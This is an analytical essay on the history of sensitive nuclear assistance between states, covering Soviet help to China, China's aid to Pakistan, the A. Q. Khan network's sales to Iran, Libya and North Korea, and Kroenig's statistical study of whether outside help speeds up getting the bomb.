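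In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated an attempt to remove him. In early July he sent a colleague to Beijing to ask for Mao's opinion, and Mao supported him. Later that month the Soviet government told China it was willing to help with advanced weapons. Shen and Xia conclude that Khrushchev did this to reward Mao for his support. They infer this largely from the sequence of events, but their explanation accounts for why the offer came in 1957, which the Taiwan crisis cannot.

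In the agreement of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised China almost everything it needed: equipment for enriching uranium, the uranium gas to start the plant, missiles, help with a test site, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints. Sixty railway wagons of missiles and related equipment arrived that December. A former Chinese minister remembered more than a thousand Soviet specialists in the nuclear programme, while Russian sources give 640.

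The Soviet Union also limited what it shared with China. Its leaders refused to let weapon scientists discuss a newer bomb there, so the scientists lectured on a 1951 bomb, and each could cover only the part he had worked on. Some visiting teachers were so afraid of giving away secrets that they repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. The Soviet Union also withheld an important part of the enrichment technology. Khrushchev later claimed that he had kept no secrets from the Chinese, which Shen and Xia call an exaggeration.

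Relations soured in August 1958, when China, without consulting Moscow, began shelling Jinmen, an island held by the Taiwanese government. Khrushchev feared that Mao was too reckless to have nuclear weapons and might drag the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. Then an American-made Sidewinder missile fell unexploded on Chinese territory. The Chinese took months to give it to the Soviets for study, and its most valuable part was missing when it arrived. The two governments still signed another nuclear agreement that September, so the break was not immediate. Kroenig gives the crisis as a reason for the Soviet help, but it did more to end that help than to bring it about.

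The Soviet Union never delivered the model bomb to China. A 2024 article by historians in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists covers the episode under the heading "Moscow's broken promise". Soviet officials first asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for the model, then complained about its security. According to a Russian oral history, the model and its documents sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year, waiting for a departure order that never came.

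The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959) gives the official explanation. Soviet leaders wrote on 20 June 1959 that the Geneva talks on banning nuclear tests might collapse if the West learned they had given China the weapon. They suggested looking at the question again in about two years and offered to go on helping China build a nuclear industry, including the production of fissile material. The letter therefore withheld the weapon but left the harder part of the programme in place. Shen and Xia think Khrushchev meant it as a warning.

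The Chinese leaders took it as a betrayal and named their first bomb project "596", after the year and month of the letter. The two governments quarrelled openly that October, and by 23 August 1960 Moscow had recalled all its nuclear specialists, who took important blueprints with them. Only nine of the thirty nuclear industrial projects the Soviet Union had promised were complete. China had to solve many design and production problems itself, but still tested a bomb in October 1964. A Soviet diplomat who had served in Beijing later called withholding the model a blunder, because it came too late to stop the programme and ended Moscow's influence over it.

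### China and Pakistan

France, Pakistan's first supplier, agreed in the 1970s to build it a reprocessing plant but withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. China's help, which Kroenig dates from 1981 to 1986, was much greater. Kroenig writes that Pakistan would have had great difficulty making the kind of bomb it now has without the Chinese weapon design. Khan claimed, in letters that later reached the Western press, that China also supplied 50 kilograms of uranium. That would have been enough for two basic bombs, since the IAEA assumes that one takes 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium.

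Kroenig's explanation fits China's nuclear aid to Pakistan better than the other two. China could not easily have sent an army to Pakistan, both countries had fought India, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could punish China severely. China also received Khan's centrifuge knowledge in return.

It is less clear why the help ended. By the mid-1980s Pakistan could enrich uranium to weapons grade itself, so it no longer needed everything China had provided. Chinese exports also continued after 1986. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan thousands of magnets for centrifuges, and in May 1996, after the United States had threatened sanctions, China publicly promised not to help nuclear facilities that were not under international inspection. Pressure therefore seems to have had some effect, but only after Pakistan had the bomb. Kroenig believes Pakistan assembled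 its first weapon in 1990.

Historians have no documents on this transfer comparable to the Chinese ones on the 1950s. The account rests mainly on intelligence reports, journalists' investigations and statements by Khan, who had reasons to emphasise the involvement of his government and its allies. The transfer almost certainly took place, but the Chinese leaders' motives can only be inferred.

### Sales, refusals and a reactor in Syria

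The two sales that look most commercial were West Germany's to Brazil and Italy's to Iraq, and neither buyer built a bomb or appears in the table as a supplier. The German agreement combined power reactors with enrichment and reprocessing technology, but the enrichment method worked poorly. Iraq's programme failed despite Italy's reprocessing equipment.

Finkelstein described how such a sale could happen. In the 1970s Jacques Chirac, later France's president, was negotiating with Iraq for oil and, without consulting anyone, agreed to sell it the type of reactor that made plutonium for French weapons. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing cancelled the offer after the head of the state electricity company warned him about it, and told officials to find Iraq a substitute that was as expensive as possible. They chose a large research reactor, which Iraq at first did not want. Israel bombed the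 reactor in 1981. Finkelstein blamed inefficiency and the pressure to export, and said that nobody was considering the political problems. He was speaking about his own former employer, so he may have preferred to blame muddle rather than something worse, but his account is a useful corrective to theories that assume governments calculate carefully.

Egypt began its unsuccessful requests to Moscow and Beijing in the 1960s, when Moscow had just seen the results of helping China. Finkelstein recalled that, before China's first test, the head of the Soviet atomic commission told French colleagues over lunch that each side should take care of its own satellites. Egyptian officials may also have met members of Khan's network, but Kroenig found no sign that they received anything. Egypt's nuclear programme remained small and civilian.

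North Korea's work in Syria is the most important case outside the table. Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and American officials later published photographs that they said showed a reactor resembling North Korea's own plutonium reactor. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it very likely was. Kroenig leaves the case out because there is no firm evidence that North Korea supplied more than a reactor. Yet Syria had no power stations that used such technology, and a reactor of this type has little use except to make plutonium. If inspectors had found plans for a reprocessing plant, Syria would have been the thirteenth recipient.

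### From American secrets to Libya

These cases form a chain that begins with theft. During the Second World War, several people on the American bomb project passed information to Soviet intelligence. The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the United States with the British team. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was largely a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, since its scientists still had to produce the plutonium and would probably have designed a working bomb without Fuchs.

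The Soviet Union started helping China with nuclear weapons nine years after its own first nuclear test. China first supplied Pakistan 23 years after Soviet help began, and Pakistan became a supplier in 1987, 13 years after France first assisted it. Pakistan sent technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and North Korea in turn seems to have built Syria's reactor.

The word "chain" can mislead, because countries more often exported technology they had developed after receiving help than passed on exactly what they had received. The 1951 bomb that Soviet scientists described to the Chinese was a later Soviet design, and China developed its own weapons after the Soviet specialists left. Pakistan's centrifuges came from the Netherlands and had nothing to do with Moscow. The clearest example of one item moving through several hands is the Chinese bomb design that inspectors found in Libya after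 the Libyan government gave up its weapons programme in 2003.

Most of the suppliers had little control over what followed. Moscow withdrew its engineers but could not stop China's programme, or prevent China from helping Pakistan twenty years later. Perrin's condition that Israel keep the secrets to itself relied on trust. It is hard to say how much difference the condition made, because disclosure would also have brought Israel trouble with Washington.

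### How often did recipients become suppliers?

Two of the twelve recipients, China and Pakistan, became suppliers. Each helped three countries, making six onward transfers in total, or an average of 0.5 per recipient. This figure depends on what is counted.

| Way of counting | Recipients | Onward transfers | Transfers per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroenig's table as it stands | 12 | 6 | 0.50 |
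| Iran counted once, though it had two suppliers | 12 | 5 | 0.42 |
| Khan treated as a private seller | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| North Korea's help to Syria added | 13 | 7 | 0.54 |
| Soviet theft and help to China added | 13 | 7 | 0.54 |

The third row leaves out Libya and North Korea, which only Pakistan supplied. The last row counts the Soviet Union, which stole its first design, as a recipient. Adding other cases could lower the figure. South Africa, for instance, built nuclear weapons but is missing from Kroenig's table, although French and South African archives show that it cooperated extensively with France on nuclear and military technology between 1964 and 1979. Counting it as a recipient that passed nothing on would lower the figure to 0.46.

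These alternatives are fairly close to one another, which might make the rate look more certain than it is. If the twelve recipients were independent and each had the same chance of becoming a supplier, two out of twelve would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with a true chance anywhere from about 2 to 48 per cent. But the recipients were not independent. If China had refused Pakistan as it refused Egypt, one onward transfer would not have happened, and perhaps Pakistan's three would not have happened either.

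Four of the twelve recipients (China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) have built nuclear weapons, and they made all six onward transfers, an average of 1.5 each. Kroenig counts none from the other eight. A recipient that never gets its plant to work has little to sell, but lack of ability cannot be the whole explanation, because Japan mastered both enrichment and reprocessing and did not become a supplier.

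Some countries in the table may yet become suppliers. China waited 23 years before helping Pakistan, so a count made in 1980 would have found seven or eight recipients and no onward transfers. Secret transfers may also be missing, although Kroenig thinks most become known within a few years. He can only judge this from the ones that became known.

The Soviet Union and Pakistan, the two best-known states to have stolen nuclear designs, both later helped other states develop nuclear technology. These two cases don't show that states that steal designs nearly always pass technology on, because the thefts are famous partly for having led to working weapons. A state that stole designs and did nothing useful with them would leave little for historians to find.

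### Suspected and possible new transfers

Russia and North Korea have grown much closer since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. North Korea has supplied shells, missiles and soldiers, and in June 2024 the two governments signed a treaty covering mutual defence and cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy. American and South Korean officials have warned that Russia might provide military technology in return for this support. In September 2025 South Korean newspapers reported that Russia had supplied reactor parts for a nuclear submarine, and the government in Seoul said it was checking. By the end of 2025 no government had published proof that Russia had given North Korea warhead designs or weapons-grade material.

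Even proof that Russia had helped North Korea's nuclear program would not add a recipient to Kroenig's table, because he counts only help to states without nuclear weapons, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Such help could still matter a great deal, because Russia could make North Korea's arsenal more reliable or help put it on submarines, and North Korea would then have better technology to sell.

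Saudi Arabia has no nuclear weapons, so help with an enrichment plant there would count as sensitive nuclear assistance. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would follow quickly if Iran developed a bomb, and Saudi officials have long refused to give up the option of enriching uranium. In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia announced that they had finished negotiating a civil nuclear cooperation agreement, which is evidence that they intend to trade in reactors and fuel. An American-built enrichment plant would be a much larger step. Even if inspectors watched the plant and American engineers ran it, building it would go against Kroenig's prediction that powerful states keep this technology to themselves.

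There is also an old allegation that Saudi Arabia helped pay for Pakistan's bomb and expects weapons, or protection, in return. Both governments have denied any such bargain. They signed a mutual defence pact in September 2025, and Pakistan's defence minister suggested that it might extend to nuclear protection, then backed away from the idea. A promise to defend Saudi Arabia with Pakistani weapons would not be sensitive assistance, since the weapons and the knowledge of how to make them would stay in Pakistan.

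## How did the A. Q. Khan network work, and did Pakistan's government approve it?

Pakistan's transfers to Iran, Libya and North Korea are the hardest of Kroenig's cases to classify. Abdul Qadeer Khan arranged all three, and he and his government have given conflicting accounts of who gave permission. The evidence on whether the government approved includes how his business grew, what he sold to each customer and who got paid.

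### The theft and the list of suppliers

Khan was a metallurgist from Bhopal, in British India, who had emigrated to Pakistan as a teenager and studied in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium. In May 1972 he took a job with FDO, a Dutch research firm that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up Urenco to enrich uranium for power stations. Laufer's *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) dates Khan's first visit to Urenco's plant at Almelo to within a week of his start at FDO. He had no official clearance for the plant, but his employers let him visit many times.

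In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered his services. Later that year Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, and he had them to himself for 16 days. Dutch intelligence officers were already watching him because he asked about matters unrelated to his work. Frits Veerman, a photographer who worked with Khan at FDO, warned that Khan was spying, and lost his job. FDO took Khan off enrichment work in October 1975. That December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

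An article from the Acronym Institute suggests that the list of companies may have been more important than the designs. Pakistan's industry was too weak to make centrifuges without foreign parts, so a blueprint was of little use without knowing where to order the parts. Khan credited his long stay in Europe and his "intimate knowledge" of its manufacturers. A Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence in 1983, but he won an appeal two years later because he had never received a proper summons.

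In Pakistan, Khan first worked for the Atomic Energy Commission and soon quarrelled with it. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him sole control of uranium enrichment and his own laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Khan first enriched uranium there in April 1978, and in 1981 President Zia ul-Haq renamed the laboratory Khan Research Laboratories.

### From buying to selling

Khan's network started as a purchasing operation for Kahuta. By August 1975, while Khan was still at FDO, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium was ordering components from Urenco's suppliers. Over the next decade Khan built a circle of engineers, dealers and manufacturers, mostly in Europe, who supplied what Pakistan could not make.

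The usual explanation of how these people became exporters starts with surplus stock. In the 1980s Pakistan replaced its first centrifuge model, the P-1, with the faster P-2 and no longer needed the old machines. Khan also reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and he could sell the extra through his suppliers. Laufer writes that Western intelligence services missed the change because they thought he was still buying only for Pakistan.

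Surplus stock cannot be the whole explanation, because Khan offered his technology for sale before he had much surplus. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report on Libya, he met a senior Libyan official in January 1984 and offered to sell him centrifuge technology. The Libyans decided the work was beyond them and declined. The agency learned of these early contacts only in 2007, so histories written soon after the network collapsed start too late. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006), for example, names Iran in 1987 as the first major customer.

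The suppliers stayed for the money. The Independent Institute quotes a dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organisation, which found that the export business offered Khan's European associates much more money than Pakistan had offered them. Perkovich (2006), in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*, also names greed as their central motive, though his description of most of the leading figures as "well-to-do Anglo-Saxons" fits badly with the Germans, Swiss, Turks and Sri Lankan whom investigators later identified. Albright and Hinderstein think Khan wanted money too, but that he also wanted Muslim countries to have the technology and resented Western efforts to control it.

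Khan openly advertised what he could supply. From 1987 his laboratory published papers on centrifuge design that included information Western governments kept secret. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation* (2005), the laboratory also printed colour brochures for prospective clients at arms fairs and reportedly offered technical help around the clock.

### Who did what

The IAEA concluded that the centrifuge know-how sold to Libya came from one source, while middlemen coordinated the rest and subcontracted the manufacturing. Khan and his laboratory therefore supplied working designs, detailed manufacturing instructions and experience of running a plant, which nobody else in the network had, so they were harder to replace than the other members.

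The fullest account of the middlemen comes from Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), who published what his officers had learned from Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. Tahir had sold air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory in the 1980s and became his chief broker. He sat in on meetings with the Libyans, placed orders and arranged shipping. A Swiss engineer, Friedrich Tinner, prepared some components and found European companies to make materials, and two Turkish businessmen supplied electrical equipment. Tahir named a British engineer as the planner of a workshop in which Libya would make its own centrifuge parts. The engineer also allegedly arranged for seven or eight Libyan technicians to go to Spain twice to train on its machines.

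Much of the manufacturing for Libya took place at Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian factory with about 30 permanent staff, who believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Tinner's son Urs worked there as a consultant. He took back the drawings whenever the staff finished a component, saying he was protecting trade secrets. The police valued the contract at about 13 million ringgit, which was then worth $3.4 million, the figure the Council on Foreign Relations cites. Laufer gives $13 million, which is probably the ringgit sum with the wrong currency sign.

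The police account has two weaknesses. Tahir took part in the crimes he described, so he had reason to understate his role. The police also cleared SCOPE's managers of knowing what they were making, and the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent group was the son of Malaysia's prime minister. The IAEA's interviews with other members of the network agree with the account on many points, but there is little independent evidence on who knew what.

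Tahir also told the police that the network was loose, with no rigid hierarchy and no head. Experts quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations describe it instead as a centralised "one-stop shop". Each description fits part of the business. Manufacturing was loosely organised, and partners could come and go. One broker reportedly failed to deliver pipes for the Libyan workshop after Libya had paid for them. The knowledge was centralised, because the designs customers were paying for came from Kahuta.

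The IAEA listed thirteen countries where companies or individuals helped to make or ship the goods for Libya: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The network was spread out partly because Khan had met many of his suppliers in Europe in the 1970s. The spread also protected the business, because each government policed only its own exporters and a factory that made one kind of part was unlikely to guess what the whole order was for. Malaysia had capable workshops, but its officials had little experience of nuclear goods. South Africa and Turkey belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but enforced its rules poorly. However, involving so many people meant that more of them could make mistakes or talk to the authorities, and American and British intelligence eventually had informants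 inside the network.

### What the customers bought

Khan named Iran, Libya and North Korea as his main customers. They bought very different things.

| | Iran | North Korea | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main deliveries | 1987 and 1994–96 | From about 1997 | 1991 and 1997–2003 |
| Goods | Drawings, sample parts, two containers of used centrifuges | About two dozen centrifuges, drawings, technical advice | 20 centrifuges, parts for 200 more, some parts for a plant of 10,000, uranium gas, a workshop, weapon documents |
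| Origin | Pakistan's surplus and goods first ordered by Libya | Pakistan | Pakistan at first, then mostly factories elsewhere |
| Reported payment | About $3 million for the two containers | Missile technology | $100 million or more |

Iran decided in the mid-1980s to look for enrichment technology on the black market after failing to obtain it openly. In February 1987 the head of its atomic energy organisation asked the prime minister to approve the purchase, and he did so within a week. The IAEA (2006) describes a handwritten page from that year on which a foreign intermediary offered a dismantled centrifuge, plans for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. Iran maintains that it took only drawings and some parts of two centrifuges. Laufer cites a belief that the 1987 deal covered 50,000 machines, as well as reports that the price was between tens and hundreds of millions of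 dollars. The handwritten page is better evidence than either figure, although nobody has identified its author.

For the next six years Iran had only three researchers working on centrifuges, and it says it had no contact with the network about its technical problems. The second deal followed in 1993. Iran says the sellers approached an Iranian company, but the agency could not confirm this. Tahir recalled that Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran in 1994 or 1995. An Iranian brought about $3 million in cash to Dubai in two briefcases, and the money went to an apartment where Khan stayed on his visits.

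The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), a report on Iran, instead concludes that Libya had originally ordered most of the equipment that reached Iran between 1994 and 1996. After the United Nations Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, the goods were left in storage in Dubai. Some shipments may have come from Kahuta and others from the Dubai warehouse. Either way, the network was selling equipment it already had, and the quality was poor. When Iran complained, the sellers compensated it in 1996 with a set of drawings for the P-2, a newer and better design.

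Libya's purchases grew much larger. It turned Khan down in 1984 but bought information and some components from him in January 1991. Its officials later said they had paid too much. Kroenig dates Pakistan's help to Libya from 1997, but the Arms Control Association dates it from the early 1990s, which agrees with the Libyans' account of the 1991 deal. Libya went back to the network in 1995 and in 1997 received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and parts for another 200. In September 2000 it received two of the newer P-2s, one of which could not be used because it lacked a finishing treatment. It then ordered 5,000 P-2s and later doubled the order to 10,000.

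Khan had no surplus large enough to fill an order like that. Each machine had about 100 parts, so the network needed about a million, and it set up production outside Pakistan to make them. The deal also included uranium gas, the workshop, training, technical support and a nearly complete set of documents for the old Chinese bomb design. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the finished plant could have made enough material for more than ten bombs a year. The network was far from delivering it. According to the Malaysian police's list, the five containers that investigators seized from a ship bound for Libya in October 2003 held about 25,000 parts, roughly one in forty of the total. When Libya gave up its programme that December, it had not received any of the rotating parts, without which a centrifuge cannot work.

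Iran had received drawings, samples and second-hand machines that it would have to learn to copy, whereas Libya was paying for a plant that others would build and help to run. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, treats the Libyan deal as the point when Khan moved from passing on Pakistan's technology to drawing on private industry around the world.

The price of the Libyan package is uncertain. Laufer reports that Khan received over $100 million from sales to Libya. RUSI repeats a story told by George Tenet, then head of the CIA. When his officers suggested a figure of $100 million to the Libyans, they replied that they thought the price was $200 million. The difference might be money promised but not yet paid, or a middleman's share. Libya gave the IAEA detailed records of its payments, but the agency's 2008 report includes no total.

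The origin of Libya's uranium gas is also disputed. Libya discussed getting 20 tonnes and received about two. Tahir said that Khan had told him about a consignment flown from Pakistan, while RUSI states that North Korea, one of Khan's customers, provided material through the network. The IAEA traced the route of the cylinders, but the impurities in the gas did not match anything in its databases.

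Less is known about North Korea than about the other two, because inspectors have never been able to investigate there. Pakistan began working with it on missiles in 1992. Khan's laboratory was responsible for the Ghauri, a Pakistani missile based on a North Korean one, and he visited North Korea at least 13 times before 2004. Laufer suspects a barter of centrifuge technology for missile technology, and suggests that Pakistan's shortage of foreign currency in 1996 may have made barter attractive. RUSI puts the number of centrifuges transferred at about two dozen, as did Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, in his 2006 memoirs. His government had reason to understate the number. Pakistan says the transfers ended in 2001, but others think they continued until 2003.

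### Offers that came to nothing

In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary who claimed to represent Khan approached Iraqi intelligence. UN inspectors found the resulting memo in 1995 at the farm of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. According to the memo, Khan was willing to provide a bomb design, help with enrichment, and route European goods through a company he owned in Dubai. The Iraqi intelligence officers thought he wanted money. The nuclear scientists suspected a trap but advised asking for a sample.

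Laufer believes Iraq turned down the offer. Albright and Hinderstein point out that war began three months later, so the Iraqis may have run out of time. Iraq's former programme leaders told inspectors that no sample ever arrived. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer, and the IAEA never established whether the memo was authentic.

Investigators have also heard that Syria and Egypt refused offers. Khan reportedly met a senior Syrian official in Beirut in the mid-1990s and proposed an enrichment plant. These reports are weaker evidence than the Iraqi documents. Some of the longer lists of suspects seem to rest on little more than where Khan travelled.

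Libya's refusal in 1984 and Iraq's doubts in 1990 suggest that customers were harder to find than one might expect. A buyer needed enough engineers to use the goods and enough confidence that the seller was genuine, because it could not sue if he was not. Iran, Libya and Iraq all came away from dealings with Khan or his representatives suspicious or dissatisfied. Khan also gave his three known customers, Iran, Libya and North Korea, an alternative to suppliers that would not sell to them.

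### The confession and the retraction

On 4 February 2004 Khan appeared on Pakistani television and confessed in English. He said he had started the transfers himself and blamed an "error of judgment". Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Khan remained under house arrest. The government said it had known nothing. In January Musharraf had said that the scientists had enjoyed "full autonomy" because the bomb programme could succeed only in secret.

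The confession is poor evidence. Khan gave it while the government was holding him, received a pardon for it, and used it to clear the people who could punish him. Pakistan prosecuted none of those it detained. It also refused to let foreign investigators question Khan directly, though the IAEA could send written questions.

In 2008 Khan retracted his confession, telling foreign journalists that he had made it under pressure. He told the Associated Press that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000, aboard a North Korean aircraft, and that Musharraf must have consented. The government denied it. In a letter he wrote in December 2003, which the *Sunday Times* published in 2009, Khan claimed that a defence adviser to Benazir Bhutto, who became prime minister in December 1988, had told him to give drawings and components to Iran.

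Khan's later statements are no more impartial than his confession, because by then he wanted to clear his name. He wrote the letter in the weeks when he could see that arrest was coming. Its claim about Iran also cannot explain the original deal, because Iran bought its first drawings in 1987, before Bhutto took office. Neither his confession nor his later account deserves much weight on whether he had permission unless other evidence supports it.

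### State policy, tolerated autonomy or a rogue sale

Kroenig classifies all three transfers as state help, which implies that Pakistan's leaders knew what Khan was doing and wanted it done, either to get something in return or to make trouble for stronger powers.

Christopher Clary (2005) reached the opposite conclusion in *The A. Q. Khan network*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. He argues that Khan was largely a rogue actor and calls the affair the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes him as finding "no proof" that the state was aware of the transfers. He thought the dangers to Pakistan were too great and the benefits too small for its leaders to have taken part, and he pointed to bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland as signs of who had profited.

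An intermediate possibility is that the government tolerated Khan's autonomy. In that case, officials didn't plan the sales but had grounds for suspicion and chose not to look closely.

Clary's argument about proof is weaker because Pakistan did not let outsiders look for any. His point about risks and benefits is better, but it assumes that Pakistan's leaders judged the risks as he did. Washington had been lenient towards Pakistan's own bomb during the war in Afghanistan, which gave them some reason to judge the risks differently. Sceptics of the government's story rely on plausibility too. Paul Leventhal, founder of the Nuclear Control Institute in Washington, told the Council on Foreign Relations that it "borders on the incredible" that the military leadership did not know. But the leadership's ignorance is more plausible because Pakistan's leaders had arranged for few people to know.

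At an event with Kroenig described by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), the physicist David Albright argued that whether Pakistan's government approved Khan's transfers depends on the customer. He thought that Khan had some higher-level support for the centrifuge transfers to North Korea, but that the government had not approved the transfers to Libya or most of those to Iran. Assessing the evidence separately for each customer is the best approach, and it leads to conclusions close to Albright's.

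Of the network's deals, the one with North Korea looks most like state policy. Pakistan's armed forces received missile technology in return, which the state badly wanted. Military officers from Khan's laboratory travelled with him, and defence programmes were exempt from ordinary export controls. In the summer of 2001 American satellites detected missile parts being loaded onto a Pakistani cargo plane near Pyongyang. Khan claimed that General Jehangir Karamat, army chief in the late 1990s, knew of the exchange. Karamat denied both this and a reported visit to North Korea in December 1997. The officers could have known about the missiles without knowing that centrifuges were part of the exchange, so even here the evidence of state approval is circumstantial.

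Iran is the most confusing case. Laufer mentions a suspected secret agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation in 1986 or 1987, under which Iranians would train in Pakistan. *The Paradoxical State*, Open's review of a book by the scholar Hassan Abbas, reports his view that proliferation from Pakistan has no single explanation. Abbas links the help for Iran to General Aslam Beg and other officers who saw advantages in other Muslim countries having the bomb. Beg became army chief only in August 1988, so his support could explain later deliveries better than it explains the 1987 deal. The mid-1990s sale, which involved used machines, cash in briefcases and a customer who complained about quality, looks like private business. The easiest reading is that some powerful officers approved of the first transfers and Khan carried on by himself.

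Kroenig's theory also does not easily explain the sale to Iran, because Pakistan borders Iran and relied heavily on American aid in 1987. The sale is less of a problem for the theory if Khan made it without permission. The theory explains Libya and North Korea much more easily, since both are far beyond the reach of Pakistan's army.

The evidence for a rogue sale is strongest in Libya's case. Pakistan gained nothing obvious from the deal, the money went to members of the network, and most of the later goods never passed through Pakistan. Musharraf forced Khan out of his laboratory in March 2001, and later admitted that suspicions about proliferation had been a critical factor. The Libyan order continued after Khan lost that post, and the largest deliveries began in December 2002. The earlier shipments are harder to explain as one man's private act, because the centrifuges sent in 1997 came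 from Pakistan's own nuclear programme. Someone else must have let them go or failed to ask where they had gone.

In 1999 Pakistan's government also published an advertisement setting out procedures for exporting nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. This does not show that the government approved the secret sales to Libya, but it is difficult to reconcile with the government knowing nothing, because it would be odd to publish rules for exporting centrifuges that it believed nobody was offering abroad.

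Albright's reading would lower the count of onward transfers. Libya would no longer count as a recipient of state help, Iran would stay because China also supplied it, and only one of Pakistan's three transfers, the one to North Korea, would count. That leaves four transfers among eleven recipients, or 0.36 per recipient, compared with 0.50 in Kroenig's table. The lower figure is the right one for studying what governments choose to do. All three transfers should still count when measuring how often technology spreads beyond its first recipient, because Libya received the bomb documents whether or not a Pakistani general had agreed.

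### When the expert is the one who decides

Pakistan's leaders and Khan had what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who knows more about the work and wants something different. The leaders, as principal, wanted a bomb quickly and in secret. Khan, as agent, wanted that too, but he also wanted money and fame, and he wanted Muslim countries to have the technology.

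Such an agent will sell when his gain outweighs the punishment multiplied by the chance of being caught. For Khan, both the punishment and that chance were small. Bhutto had freed him from the atomic energy commission's supervision, and secrecy kept ordinary auditors from his accounts. Hardly anyone outside his laboratory could have told if he ordered twice as many components as Kahuta needed. By the 1990s he was also a national hero, and Albright and Hinderstein report that officials feared a crackdown on him would seriously disrupt Pakistan's own weapons programme.

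The freedom that let Khan build an enrichment plant so quickly also let him sell the technology. Clary argues more generally that states find it hard to balance an abstract idea of safety against the immediate need for speed and flexibility. He uses the case against scholars who expected new nuclear states to guard their arsenals well because the weapons were precious. Those scholars can partly answer him, because nobody has shown that Pakistan lost a bomb. Khan sold knowledge, old machines and a list of suppliers, which he could do without immediately weakening Pakistan.

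The theory also explains why the three readings are so hard to tell apart. A government that wanted to pass on technology without being blamed would have reason to let an ambitious scientist act freely and ask him few questions, since it could disown him if the sales came to light. A careless government would therefore leave much the same evidence as a cunning one, unless documents or witnesses showed what the leaders had been told.

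Some states are more exposed to rogue sellers than others. RUSI argues that North Korea's system of government probably gives them fewer openings, and that its leaders would have to approve any exports. Pakistan was close to the other extreme between 1976 and 2001. Its government changed often, its two nuclear establishments were rivals, and its army shared power with civilians for much of the period.

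Removing Khan did not return the technology to state control, because by then he had his own agents. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form. Members of the network also held documents on making weapon components, and these documents were more up to date than a related paper found in Iran. Albright and Hinderstein warned that the centrifuge files, which are easy to copy and hide, could become the core of a new network.

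## Does outside help make a state more likely to get the bomb?

Three of the twelve countries that received sensitive nuclear assistance had built the bomb by 2000, and six other countries had built it without that help. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* was the first study to test statistically whether such help made countries more likely to build the bomb. Earlier statistical studies examined whether countries wanted nuclear weapons, or were rich and industrialised enough to make them, but left out what they obtained from abroad.

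Help brings working designs and practical experience. He also expected recipients to save money and to come close to a weapon before other governments noticed, which would leave those governments few ways to stop them.

### An eightfold rise in risk

Kroenig's data contain one observation per country per year between 1945 and 2000, for a total of 5,901 observations on 156 countries. Each records whether the country had ever received sensitive assistance and whether it got the bomb that year, either by exploding a nuclear device or by assembling a weapon it could deliver.

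He analysed the data with a hazard model, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive on different treatments. The hazard is the chance that a country without the bomb gets it in a given year. Each time a country gets the bomb, the model compares it with the countries that still lack one and estimates which characteristics set it apart. The model has the form

hazard = baseline hazard × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

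The baseline can change over time but is the same for every country. Each x is a characteristic of the country, and each b measures how strongly that characteristic raises or lowers the hazard. For sensitive assistance, x is 1 if the country has ever received any and 0 if it has not, so assistance multiplies the hazard by e to the power b. Kroenig's main estimate of b was 2.093, which gives a hazard ratio of 8.11. He reports this as a 711 per cent increase in the hazard.

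That estimate controls for other factors that might affect whether a country builds the bomb, including its income per head, whether it has a long-standing rival, whether a nuclear-armed ally protects it, how democratic it is and how much it trades. The strongest of these factors is industrial capacity, which Kroenig defines as making steel and being able to generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Countries that met this threshold had about 30 times the hazard of similar countries that did not.

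He also made the comparison in other ways. The ranges in the last column follow from his standard errors.

| Comparison | Countries | Observations | Hazard ratio for help | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states, ignoring other characteristics | 156 | 5,901 | 27.7 | 4.3 to 179 |
| All states, allowing for other characteristics | 156 | 5,901 | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
| Only states pursuing nuclear weapons | 18 | 398 | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
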